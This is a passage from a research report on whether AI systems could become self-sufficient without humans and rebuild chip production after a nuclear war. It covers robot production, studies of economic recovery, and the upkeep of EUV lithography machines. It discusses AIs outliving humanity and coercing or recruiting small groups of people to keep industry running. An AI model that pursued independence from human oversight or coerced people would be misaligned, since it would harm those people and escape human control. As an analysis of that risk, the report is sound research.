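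This requires much more than keeping the power on. The AIs could make extra copies for a while by shrinking their own software, but once those savings ran out, they would have to mine quartz, make wafers, print chips and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would also need substitutes for scarce materials and protection from rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI systems clearly could not do all this yet.

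An AI's ability to do the work would not be enough either. Cotra gives the example of an AI that could run power plants through robots, in a world where people still run them. If everyone died, the AI might struggle to build the robots it needed to maintain the grid. Cotra considers it a strength of her definition that it depends on deployment, because she expects AI companies, fabs and toolmakers to automate their work as soon as they can. She thinks regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay this by no more than a couple of years. A nuclear war could easily happen during that delay, and only robots already installed could take over at once.

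Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She writes that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AIs could probably continue for centuries. But a plague would leave every factory standing, so a war that destroyed factories could still stop an AI population that met her definition.

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages of automation. An industry reaches what she calls adequacy when its machines can produce anything at all without people. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would slow it down more than losing the people, and supremacy when it would produce more with no people involved. Farming has not reached adequacy, because if nobody could do farm work, combine harvesters would sit idle and output would fall to zero, however much the machines contribute today.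 Similarly, machines might do 95% of the work in a chip supply chain, but if nobody can do the other 5%, it produces no chips.

### Hands, repairs and numbers

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated the forecast with Cotra in Asterisk. He put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10 or 20% chance it would never happen. He accepted that AI might be clever enough within ten years, but doubted that it would have enough good bodies to operate.

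One of his reasons was the human hand, which has a great many touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Robots can dance fairly easily but have difficulty picking up an object without crushing it. The interviewer cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record the data a robot would need to learn touch. Cotra suspected that robots were limited more by their brains than by their bodies.

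The evidence from 2026 gives some support to Cotra. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, the best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of human ones. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* reports that a spin-off of the robot maker AgiBot has launched a hand with touch sensing over its whole surface. This is the company's own description, but it suggests that the lack of sensors is a temporary problem. Yet according to The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact*, robots still struggle to fold a bedsheet. If their hands are as good as reported, control is probably the weaker part.

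Factory trials show that humanoid robots still have narrow skills. Centrum.cz's Czech report *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* describes a humanoid that spent eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina doing nothing but loading sheet-metal parts, 90,000 in all. Humanoids slow down or stop when the part or its position changes. An engineering dean quoted in 潮新闻's Chinese report *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026) says that even tightening screws is hard for them, because threads run in both directions and some nuts are not quite the standard size. Maintaining a lithography machine is presumably much harder.

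Lee also worried about repairs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen humanoids that load parts at a Chinese bearing factory. They succeed more than 98% of the time, but take 35 to 40 seconds to do a job that a skilled worker does in about 15. In a year they ran for around 1,000 hours and handled over 60,000 parts. At their usual speed, that many parts would take about 600 hours, so the 1,000 hours are probably the total for the whole group, or about half of what one full-time employee works in a year.

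Durability also determines how many robots a given output can sustain. Factories that made ten million robots a year could maintain 50 million if each robot lasted five years, but only about 190,000 if each lasted a week and nobody could repair it.

Lee and Cotra differ on how many robots would be enough. Lee spoke of 100 million or a billion, and thought reaching that number would take 10 to 20 years from a prototype with all the abilities of a person. Cotra spoke of millions of bodies for an AI civilisation of reasonable size. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, they estimate that factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that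 5 to 10 million is plausible. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint. Production at these rates would meet Cotra's requirement within a few years, but not Lee's.

Production has grown quickly since then, though estimates differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two estimates of worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026, 19,100 and more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from China alone. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports that another Chinese industry group claimed over 40,000 but did not disclose how it had counted. Even the lowest of these six-month figures is higher than Denain and Rivière's estimate for all of 2025.

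Lee said in the debate that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. By that test, he should have moved somewhat towards Cotra's view. But he also wanted to see progress on cost and repairability. Costs have fallen. Hindustan Times reports that the average cost of a humanoid from Unitree, a leading Chinese maker, dropped by 72% between 2023 and 2025. There is much less evidence on repairability. Denain and Rivière say that customers buy most humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots cannot yet do much useful work. Some of the newer ones are consumer products, such as the PrimeBOT models that start at about $3,000, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*.

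### Scattered work and the people who might do it

Even good robots would have to be where the work is. Lee's examples were mining, logging, replacing cables on telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect fibre. If robots can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be at that mine to do the rest. Cotra expected general-purpose robots to learn such jobs at the same time, much as language models learned many kinds of mental work from one broad training process. They also disagreed about whether AIs would have the unwritten knowledge of fab engineers.

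Cotra thought that an AI might avoid most of this work by developing a different technology. AIs in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepted that enough intelligence would probably produce some such method, but thought it might take decades. He pointed out that aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, yet nobody can build a machine that lands on a branch as efficiently as a bird. After a nuclear war, this route would have the advantage of needing laboratories rather than EUV machines, at least at first. But it depends on an invention that nobody has made, so it is a poor basis for estimating a recovery time.

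An AI could largely do without experts long before it could do without people. Cotra asked about an AI that guided unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. She wondered whether millions of robots might need only thousands of people for the remaining tasks. Lee thought an AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, but that it would need tens of millions of willing people. He later said he didn't know whether the number was in the millions or the hundreds of millions. Cotra guessed that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

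Cotra wanted these numbers because an AI could more easily coerce or recruit a small group. If billions of people survived a nuclear war, there would be enough people even by Lee's figures, since thirty million workers would be only 1% of three billion survivors. But those workers would have to be at the right mines, plants and ports, have food and transport, and choose this work over growing food or rebuilding their homes.

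### Fabs without operators

Fabs are probably among the easier places to automate. Machines already process the wafers, and in modern fabs overhead vehicles carry them between machines. Lee guessed that most routine tasks in fabs were already automatic, and that people were there mainly to fix machines. If he is right, replacing the remaining operators would bring a fab only a little closer to running without people, because it would still need somebody to diagnose faults, open the machines and fit new parts.

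They also disagreed about how much chipmakers would gain from automating further. Lee doubted that a fab would run dramatically faster without people, so the main saving might be wages. The interviewer answered that the United States lacks enough trained people to expand chip production, and Cotra added that demand for AI chips was already straining TSMC and would create strong economic pressure to make more. These are good reasons to expect more automation in fabs, but not necessarily at the chemical plants and parts makers that supply them. Cotra considered it an open research question how automated TSMC is now and how many people, machines and power plants it takes to sustain today's AI.

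### The industrial explosion

Some writers expect automation to spread very quickly once robots can do most physical work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) calls this the industrial explosion. Adding machines has never been enough to make industry grow explosively, because people had to operate them and the population grew slowly. If AI and robots could replace almost all skilled labour, factories could make the robots, chips and power plants for more factories, and industry would keep doubling without needing more workers.

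They estimate the speed in two ways. The first is for a set of automated factories that can build an equal set in two years. If three-quarters of them are busy doing so, the total grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half years. The second is based on a robot's payback time. A robot that works around the clock could do the work of five employees who each earn $50,000 a year, or $250,000 in total. If it cost $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, it would pay for itself in less than six months.

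The second estimate assumes that a robot works as fast as a person. If it worked at 40% of human speed, as the robots in the bearing factory did, its work would be worth $100,000 a year and it would take 16 months to pay for itself. It would also have to stay in use and in working order for all 16 months, and the dozen robots in that factory fell far short of that.

Binder (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, using US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. If all labour were automated and output reinvested, production could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Growth would be slower at first, and he expects electricity generation to take about four years to double for the first time. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a gradual start, because people would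 have to help build the first capable robots.

Binder also argues that if robots could not do one task in 20, this would matter less than it seems, because the people freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This is reasonable for a peacetime economy with time to retrain and move people, but a war would leave fewer workers and much less transport. The tables also describe whole industries, so they cannot show that every leading-edge fab depends on a single firm for its EUV machines.

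### A half-automated industry after a war

Partial automation would help most where survivors could do the remaining jobs with instructions from an AI. An unstaffed fab that needed 500 newcomers would be easier to restart than one that needed 5,000. But companies automate the easy work first, so those 500 jobs would probably include most of the difficult ones.

Automation could also leave an industry with fewer spare experts. If ten engineers know how to do a certain repair, and each has an even chance of dying in the war, the chance that all ten die is about one in a thousand. If automation had reduced the team to two, it would be one in four. Colleagues tend to live near each other, so the real risk is higher in both cases. A chipmaker that automated 90% of its work could therefore be more vulnerable to losing people than one that had automated less, unless its AI had learned the repair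 and had a robot that could do it.

In the cut-off case, automation would do little about the immediate problem, because a robot cannot run a fab that has no photoresist. The robots would also need spare parts, which come largely from China. Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı*, a Turkish report on figures from the market researcher IDC, says that Chinese companies shipped more than 95% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, and that customers in China bought 78% of them. A fab in Arizona that relied on Chinese humanoids would therefore depend on one more foreign supplier. Robots should at least be easier to make again than chips. Denain and Rivière note that a robot's reducers need accuracy in micrometres rather than nanometres, and no clean rooms.

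The destroyed case depends on what the surviving machines could make. If 1% of a fully automated industry survived, it would need between six and seven doublings to regain its former size. That would take about seven years at Binder's rate of one doubling a year, or about 17 years if each doubling took two and a half years. Both figures assume that the surviving 1% contains at least one working example of everything needed to copy the whole industry, including a way to make EUV machines. Without a way to make them, the industry could regain its former output of steel, motors and robots but still be unable to make the processors that its AI ran on.

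## How fast an industrial economy recovers from nuclear attack

The growth rates in those forecasts assume that nothing interrupts the economy. Earlier researchers studied how an ordinary economy, run by people, would recover from a nuclear attack. *Global Nuclear Effects* (Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams, 2025), a survey for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that they published more than 30 studies between the 1950s and the 1980s. Most of the studies concern the United States, and their estimates of recovery time range from a few years to never.

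### The race between stocks and production

In 1963 the economist Sidney Winter described recovery as a race to restore production before stocks run out. Survivors live at first on what is left in warehouses, tanks and shops while they repair the factories. Hill (1987), in *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery*, a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, treats winning this race as the basic condition for recovery. If production catches up with consumption in time, the economy can support itself. If it does not, people have to consume less, which probably reduces production further. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described this downward spiral in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979). The office expected the spiral to stop somewhere, but possibly not before the country had returned to "the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages".

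The speed of recovery can determine whether fuel stocks last until refineries meet demand. Suppose, using invented numbers, that refineries at first supply 40% of the fuel that survivors need. If output rises by 2.5 percentage points a month, it meets demand after two years. Until then, stocks have to cover a total shortfall equal to 7.2 months of full demand, so an eight-month stock is enough. If output rises half as fast, the same stock runs out after 16 months, when refineries still supply only 60% of demand.

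Every good without a substitute has its own race, and a country with full granaries can still lose the one for diesel.

### Forecasts of recovery within about a decade

The best-known optimistic forecast came from Dresch and Baum at the Stanford Research Institute in 1973. They divided the US economy into 15 sectors and, like Binder, used a table of what the sectors buy from one another. They simulated attacks of 250 to 1,250 megatons, removed the destroyed capacity and let the economy invest in rebuilding. Stoutland and colleagues report that simulated US output returned to 80% of its pre-attack level within nine years of a 500-megaton attack. Hill's account is more optimistic and says output could recover fully within a decade even after the heavier attacks.

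The forecast depends heavily on its assumptions. Dresch and Baum assumed that two dollars of new capital would add one dollar to yearly output. On that assumption, an economy that invests a fifth of its output grows by 10% a year and goes from 40% of its pre-attack level to 80% in a little over seven years. Sastry, Romm and Tsipis (1987), at MIT, point out in *Nuclear Crash* that the model assumed steady growth after the second year, on the grounds that firm government control would prevent disruption. When Dresch and Baum simulated an attack on oil refineries, output fell to 22% of its pre-attack level in the second year and jumped to 61% in the third, largely because they had assumed that lost plant takes two years to replace. The MIT group estimates that building a refinery or power station usually takes ten years in peacetime. Dresch and Baum called their results upper limits.

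A model with few sectors also makes substitution too easy. If an attack destroyed every steelworks but spared the aluminium smelters, a model with one "metals" sector would show every customer receiving somewhat less metal. Sastry and colleagues note that aluminium can't easily replace steel in a locomotive shaft. Hill adds that these models are also too pessimistic in one respect, because they allow no substitution between sectors, whereas survivors would improvise. One study he cites proposed a simple emergency unit that would turn crude oil into diesel long before a proper refinery could be rebuilt. But improvisation helps only where a workable alternative exists, so a broad model is too optimistic about a product such as EUV photoresist.

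Finer tables do not fully solve this. A 1977 study of the aluminium industry, which Hill quotes, looked at a table with 367 sectors. Some inputs had a low dollar value but no suitable substitute, and others, such as the heat-resistant brick that lines furnaces, did not appear at all. The study concluded that ranking ingredients for rebuilding by cost was meaningless. Chipmaking has many inputs of this kind.

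Hill writes that most of the early studies were favourable, but that nobody had produced a definitive quantitative answer, and that the published figures only suggest what could happen if money, law and government kept working. Stoutland and colleagues summarise his review more strongly, as concluding that the economy could recover from even large attacks within just a few years.

### When one industry holds back the rest

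The Office of Technology Assessment compared several kinds of attack on the United States instead of making a single forecast. It thought the economy's survival would not be in doubt after a strike on military targets alone, but it could not say whether the surviving factories would be adequate after a large attack that also hit industry and cities. Essential goods other than medicines would probably last for a while, because fewer people would be left to use them. The hardest problems would be organisational. For example, people hesitate to leave home for work if looters may come, and they want to be paid in money that will buy something.

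Of the scenarios in *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, the attack on oil refineries is closest to the problem of chips. Ten Soviet missiles, each with several warheads, destroy about two-thirds of US oil refining. Most workers and equipment survive, but the remaining refineries can raise their output by only about 4%, and new ones take years to build. Unemployment spreads from the car industry to steel, tourism and roadside restaurants. The Office still expected the economy to recover eventually but gave no date.

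Sastry and colleagues at MIT reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about a similar attack. They used a model that the Federal Emergency Management Agency had commissioned, in which a shortage in one sector slows repairs in others, which in turn worsens the original shortage. They simulated 239 weapons aimed at refineries, fuel stores, pipelines and ports. In the simulation, the attack killed about 20 million people immediately and destroyed only 8% of US manufacturing capacity, yet the economy collapsed. They warned that most of the population could starve within months and that the survivors could live at near-medieval levels for decades.

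They also tested the effect of a transport bottleneck, starting from a different attack that had spread its damage evenly across the economy. When lack of fuel held transport back for three years, output stayed at around 10% of its pre-attack level for the whole 25-year simulation. When the bottleneck lasted a year or a year and a half, output stayed at about a quarter of that level. The group cautions that the model shows trends and cannot predict exact levels of output. Neither model can be used to find how long a missing industry takes to rebuild, because the user has to supply that number. The researchers chose the length of the bottleneck, just as Dresch and Baum chose two years for replacing capital.

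A pessimistic 1982 study from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded that recovery might be impossible and that, if it was possible, 40 or 50 years was more reasonable than earlier estimates. According to Stoutland and colleagues, the study stressed how much key industries depend on each other, and predicted that mass loan defaults, unpaid wages and lost financial records would bring down the banks. This judgement about institutions is hard to test.

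### From 3% destroyed to a quarter of output lost

A more recent estimate starts from past disasters. Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War*, considered a war between the United States and Russia. Jehn explains the method in Existential Crunch's *End time economics*, an essay in his review of research on societal collapse:

1. The researchers drew up plausible lists of targets and compared the areas the weapons would destroy with the location of industry. About 3% of the world's industrial capacity lay within those areas.
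2. They collected cases in which a disaster had put part of an economy's industry out of action, from major hurricanes to the Second World War, along with some modelling studies. For each, they compared the share of industry lost with the fall in output that followed.
3. They used this relationship to estimate the effect of losing 3%. The result was a fall of about a quarter in world industrial output (24% in Jehn's essay, 25% in the study's abstract).

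Output thus falls eight times as much as capacity. It is believable that output would fall by more than capacity, because even undamaged factories stop when they lose a supplier. The MIT simulation, in which 8% of manufacturing is destroyed, shows the same pattern in a more extreme form.

The exact figure is much less certain. After a hurricane, repair crews, spare parts and loans arrive from places the storm missed, and firms elsewhere fill some of the orders. The world as a whole has no such outside help, so the real loss could be larger. It could also be smaller, because industry in Brazil or Indonesia may depend less on American and Russian factories than parts of a national economy depend on each other. None of the past cases involved nuclear weapons on this scale, and the modelling studies have the weaknesses that the historical approach was meant to avoid.

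The estimate omits the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude explosions, which can damage electronics over a wide area. Blouin and colleagues say such explosions might make the disruption even worse, but that researchers understand these effects poorly. The estimate also leaves out Taiwan and South Korea, which a war between the United States and Russia need not involve. If the war spared them, most leading-edge fabs would be in the cut-off case, with some of their suppliers gone. Finally, the estimate gives the size of the fall but not its duration, so turning it into a recovery time requires further assumptions.

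### Germany and Japan after 1945

People who are optimistic about recovery usually cite Germany and Japan. Both suffered far more damage in the Second World War than a single nuclear weapon could do, and both recovered strongly. Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their earlier populations in about ten years.

Germany's recovery began late, mainly because of economic policy rather than war damage. The occupying powers kept the Nazi system of price controls, with relative prices close to those of 1936. At those prices many firms could not cover their costs, so they produced little. Workers had plenty of money but hardly anything to spend it on, and high taxes gave them even less reason to work. In June 1948 a reform replaced the currency, lifted controls and changed the taxes, and production rose dramatically. Hill acknowledges that Allied restrictions on the economy and general disorganisation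 also played a part, though one economist he cites considered them secondary. An economy can evidently lose three years even when many of its factories are usable. Survivors with an intact fab could make the same mistake if, for example, they kept price controls that made purified gases unprofitable to sell.

The recoveries of Hiroshima, Germany and Japan after the Second World War are a poor guide to recovery from a global nuclear war, for several reasons. A one-megaton weapon releases nearly 70 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. That bomb exploded in the air and left little lingering fallout, so outside help could reach the city almost at once, as Sastry and colleagues point out. Germany and Japan could also buy food and machinery from the United States, whose factories the war had not damaged. Studies of earthquakes and floods suggest how much a functioning economy outside the damaged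 area matters. Hill found that these disasters generally have no lasting effect on a regional economy. According to one study he quotes, the region's economic health depends much more on the growth of the national economy than on the disaster.

The technology was easier to replace as well. Steelworks, coal mines and truck factories existed in many countries in 1945, and no firm had a worldwide monopoly on their essential equipment, so the loss of a German steelworks was local. Destroying ASML's plant in Veldhoven would deprive the whole world of new EUV machines.

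### Food, labour and trade

The Cold War forecasts mostly leave out what a war could do to the climate. The MIT group excluded it because they had no reliable way to model it, and the Office of Technology Assessment's account of recovery assumes no significant ecological damage. Even the grim forecasts therefore assume a roughly normal growing season.

In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight, making the surface colder and drier. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviews estimates for a regional war that put five million tonnes of soot into the air. Average temperatures could fall by up to 1.8°C and rainfall by 8%, and world production of major crops could fall by 3 to 16% on average. The crop estimates exclude losses from shortages of fuel, fertiliser, seeds or farm workers. A global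 war could produce far more soot. One study in the review estimates that 150 million tonnes would cut the world's catch of wild sea fish by 30%, at a time when people would need other food to replace lost crops.

Scientists dispute how severe the cooling would be because they disagree about how much soot the fires would make and how much would rise above the rain clouds, where it could stay for years. If most of the soot stayed low, rain would wash it out within weeks and harvests would suffer much less. The National Academies committee says that researchers lack the data and models to link a particular war to precise effects on society.

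Some of the effects on industry do not depend on the exact temperature. Hungry or displaced people leave their jobs to look for food and safety, and those who stay may have to work on farms, especially if there is no fuel for tractors. A fab can lose its staff this way even if its buildings are intact. According to the National Academies review, crop losses would be worst north of about 30 degrees latitude, which includes South Korea, the Netherlands, nearly all of Japan and most of the United States. Taiwan is further south, but like Japan and South Korea it imports much of its food, so chipmakers in all three would suffer if exporting countries kept their harvests.

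Farmers would adapt to some extent. Jehn's essay describes a simulation of a war between India and Pakistan in which the world's supply of calories fell by 10 to 12%. Food prices rose sharply but soon fell as farmers replaced livestock and vegetables with staple crops. The simulation left out the bombs' destruction and assumed that world trade continued as before, so it is closer to a best case than a forecast.

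Losing trade could also prevent recovery by itself. In one of the MIT tests, imports stopped completely after the evenly spread attack. If they returned to normal within five years, US output followed much the same path as when imports were available from the start, but if they took ten years, the economy collapsed within a few years. This threshold is no more precise than the rest of the model, but the US economy of the 1980s probably depended less on imports than any chipmaking country does now.

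### Total output and chips

A country's economic output can be high even if it has lost its most difficult technologies. In an optimistic 1960s forecast that Hill describes, the heavier of two attacks would kill 90 million Americans and destroy more than a third of the country's capital, yet the survivors could still live about as well as people had in the late 1950s. Even with all its factories working, the America of that time could not have made anything like a modern processor. The first integrated circuit dates from 1958.

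It also adds everything up by price, so if leading-edge chips made up 1% of an economy's output, the total could return to 99% of its prewar level without them. Other industries would suffer from the shortage, but they could fall back on older chips or on methods that need none. Survivors would probably spend their first resources on food, fuel, housing and hospitals. All of these raise total output, and some would compete with fabs for engineers and electricity.

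Most of the studies cover the recovery of a single country, but chipmaking depends on several. US output could return to its prewar level even if no one in Europe made another EUV machine. Hill considered the international economy the most neglected subject in the literature. He also asked for more research on the makers of electronic controls for factories, who bought important parts largely from two regions of the United States. Chipmakers now depend in a similar way on single suppliers around the world.

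Chip production could sometimes recover before total output does. In the cut-off case, a government might give one surviving fab priority for power, transport and imported chemicals while the rest of the country was still poor. In the destroyed case, chip production would probably recover long after that of most other goods, because the industries that make chipmaking tools would have to be rebuilt first. A recovery time for the whole economy, whether nine years or fifty, could therefore be too long or too short for chips. A better estimate has to start with the machines, materials and people a fab needs, and how long each would take to replace.

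## Whether EUV lithography machines could be kept running or built again

The EUV lithography machine would probably be the hardest machine in a leading-edge fab to replace, because only ASML makes it. Even a machine that survived a war undamaged would probably need new parts within months, and many of those parts come from factories that the war might destroy or cut off.

### How an EUV machine prints a pattern

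The smallest feature a lithography machine can print follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × λ ÷ NA

ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, explains the terms. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ depends on the optics and the printing process. ASML's standard EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and have an NA of 0.33. With a k₁ of 0.32, they can print features of 13 nanometres, the resolution listed in Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. With the same k₁, the best DUV machines, which use 193-nanometre light and have an NA of 1.35, could print features of about 46 nanometres, and ASML's newest EUV machines, called High NA, could print features of about 8 nanometres with their NA of 0.55.

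Light of such a short wavelength is difficult to handle. Almost all materials absorb it, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. These materials include air and glass, so the machine works in a near-vacuum and has mirrors instead of lenses. It prints a pattern as follows:

1. A droplet generator shoots about 50,000 tiny drops of molten tin into a vacuum vessel every second.
2. A powerful carbon dioxide laser hits each drop twice. A weak pulse flattens the drop, and a much stronger one turns it into a plasma (a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons), which gives off EUV light. A diagram by Fomenkov (2017), in *Light sources for EUV lithography*, shows a small laser that produces the pulses and a chain of amplifiers, on the floor below the fab, that strengthens them.
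3. A large curved mirror called the collector gathers the light and sends it to the scanner, the part of the machine that does the printing.
4. Mirrors in the scanner direct the light onto the mask, which carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. The mask is also a mirror, with a coating that absorbs light wherever the wafer should stay dark.
5. More mirrors shrink the image to a quarter of its size and focus it on the wafer. Each mirror has a coating of many thin layers, which reflect a little light each and most of it together.
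6. The mask and the wafer move on separate platforms, called stages, while the light scans across them. Sensors track both stages so that each new layer lines up with those below. Tom's Hardware reports that two machines of one recent model can match each other to within 1.1 nanometres.

At this accuracy, a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter, according to ASML.

Very little of the laser's energy reaches the wafer. According to figures ASML presented around 2018, the laser delivers 40 kilowatts, and the tin converts up to 6% of this into EUV light, or 2,400 watts. Only about a tenth of that light, some 250 watts, enters the scanner. Each mirror in the scanner absorbs roughly 30% of the light that hits it, so less than 3% is left after ten mirrors (0.7^10). The light source's power therefore largely determines how many wafers a machine can print in an hour.

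### Nine hundred suppliers and one maker of mirrors

An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components and typically costs $200–300 million, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*. ASML buys about 80% of what goes into its machines from about 900 suppliers. Many are the only source of their part, because EUV parts are so specialised that a second supplier often makes no economic sense.

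The most important supplier is Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company that alone makes ASML's mirrors, including the collectors. ASML warns that if Zeiss could not make optics for a long time, ASML would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser amplifiers, and ASML builds light sources at its own plant in San Diego. ASML also has factories in Berlin, Connecticut, South Korea and Taiwan. If a war destroyed Veldhoven, there would still be people in several countries who understood parts of the machine, but none of the remaining plants would ever have assembled a whole one.

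Toolmaking has never been interrupted on the scale that a nuclear war would cause. In January 2022, a fire damaged part of ASML's Berlin plant, which makes components for EUV machines, and the company soon said that it expected no significant effect on that year's output. But the fire was small and ASML's other suppliers were still working, so the episode is weak evidence of how the company would cope with losing many suppliers at once.

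ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, four of them High NA, up from 44 in 2024. A summary of an investor call in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) puts 2026 output at about 65 standard EUV machines, and MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports that ASML could make at least 80 in 2027.

The number of EUV machines already in fabs matters more to survivors. *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, Chen's summary of a conference talk, puts about 100 in use in mid-2021. If ASML added between 40 and 48 a year after that, there were about 300 at the end of 2025.

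Service and upgrades for all types of its machines brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales, and the company employs around 10,000 people in customer support. A fab after a war would still need repairs but could do without upgrades, so these figures overstate the minimum upkeep. Much of the money pays for making machines faster. Service and upgrade sales reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, well above forecast, mainly because of demand for upgrades, according to the *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

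### How long a machine would run without ASML

In a cut-off fab, two parts of the light source would soon cause trouble.

The collector faces the tin plasma and gradually loses reflectivity. A 2016 account on SemiWiki, an industry website, reports that a collector in a 125-watt source lost 40% of its reflectivity after 100 billion pulses, or 23 days of continuous firing. Chen reports much slower wear by 2021, with a loss of 10% after 200 billion pulses, or 46 days. If the loss continued at that rate, the collector would lose half its reflectivity after about ten months. The machine would still work, but each exposure would take about twice as long. A commercial fab would replace the collector well before then, but a fab already limited by a shortage of photoresist might accept the slower exposures.

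The droplet generator is a more immediate problem, because the machine can't produce light without droplets. SemiWiki reports that generators ran for about 100 hours in 2015, and that one at ASML ran for around 900 hours by 2016. Replacing one took eight hours, down from 14. If each lasted 900 hours, a machine in constant use would need about ten generators a year. WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019) describes a later ASML design that workers can refill with tin without shutting the machine down, so today's generators may last considerably longer between replacements.

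Pellicles also wear out. These thin membranes keep stray particles off the mask and have to withstand intense EUV light. A fab that ran out could print without them, but a particle on the mask could then cause the same defect on many chips. Laser amplifiers, pumps and electronics would fail less predictably.

According to Chen, EUV machines were available for work only 75% to 95% of the time in mid-2021, even with ASML's full support. New models are less available at first. Bits&Chips' *ASML expects High NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end* reports that in 2026 the High NA machines were still below the availability expected of mature equipment, although ASML was applying what it had learned from maintaining older machines.

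ASML reuses 90% of the parts that customers and its own factories return, so a large share of the spare parts supply consists of repaired parts. If shipping stopped, fabs could not send worn parts to the repair shops. ASML has begun to repair more parts close to its customers, which would make a cut-off fab less dependent on the Netherlands.

ASML also has support staff in Chandler, Arizona, and opened a training academy in nearby Phoenix in 2025, so a cut-off fab in Arizona would have experienced people to call on. A fab without such people would be far worse off. ASML says that engineers with the right expertise are scarce and that other industries usually cannot supply them. Its engineers already use AI to diagnose faults, which might help newcomers find out what was wrong with a machine, but not make the part needed to fix it.

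Given these lifetimes, a machine in constant use with no spares would probably stop within weeks or a few months. A fab with a good stock of spares would last longer. It could also run its machines only part of the time, since the collector wears out mainly while the light source is firing. However, repeatedly cooling and reheating the tin might damage the droplet generator.

### Moving machines and stripping them for parts

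Survivors could also keep some machines going by taking parts from others. Suppose a fab has 20 machines and runs only four, so that each has five sets of parts. If a collector is usable for ten months, five collectors would last just over four years. If a droplet generator runs for 900 hours, five would last only about six months. A local workshop that learned to refurbish the generators could therefore keep the fab running for years longer, until some other part ran out.

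Parts from one EUV model would not always fit another. ASML designed its High NA machines to share as much as possible with the standard ones, but their higher numerical aperture (NA) requires different mirrors.

A single EUV machine could support production of about 600,000 large AI processors a year at the illustrative yield of 45% for such chips, or about 25,000 if the fab were dirtier and only 2% of them worked. By Chen's figures, about 100 machines exposed some 11 million wafers in the second quarter of 2021, or about 1,250 a day each. At that rate, one machine could support about 23,000 finished wafers a year if a processor needs 20 EUV layers. Each wafer has room for about 60 processors of eight square centimetres.

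One or two surviving machines could thus be enough to supply an AI with new processors, if the fab's other equipment and materials were available. Relying on so few would be risky, because a single broken part could stop production.

Survivors might have to move the remaining machines to another site. ASML's engineers routinely take new machines apart for shipping and reassemble them at the customer's fab, sometimes leaving part of the final testing until then to speed up delivery. But survivors might have to realign the mirrors and stages without the alignment equipment, software and colleagues those engineers can consult. Transport can also cause damage that is hard to find.

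How long this would take is uncertain. heise online's *Lithography systems* reports that chips from a new production line reach the shops more than a year after ASML delivers the machine. Making and packaging the chips takes about four months of that time. A year and a half to two years seems a reasonable guess for a moved machine with experienced staff, but it might never work properly without them.

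Lithography machines seem able to last for decades with support. About 95% of the systems ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Most of these are DUV machines, which have no tin plasma to damage their optics, so the figure is encouraging for survivors who want to make older chips, but much less so for those who want to keep EUV machines running.

### From one watt to volume production

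If the war destroyed every EUV machine, or they all eventually failed, survivors would have to re-create the technology. Japanese researchers projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s, and ASML shipped its first system for high-volume manufacturing in 2018, more than 30 years later. Researchers spent much of that time finding out whether EUV could work and which approach was best, which survivors would already know.

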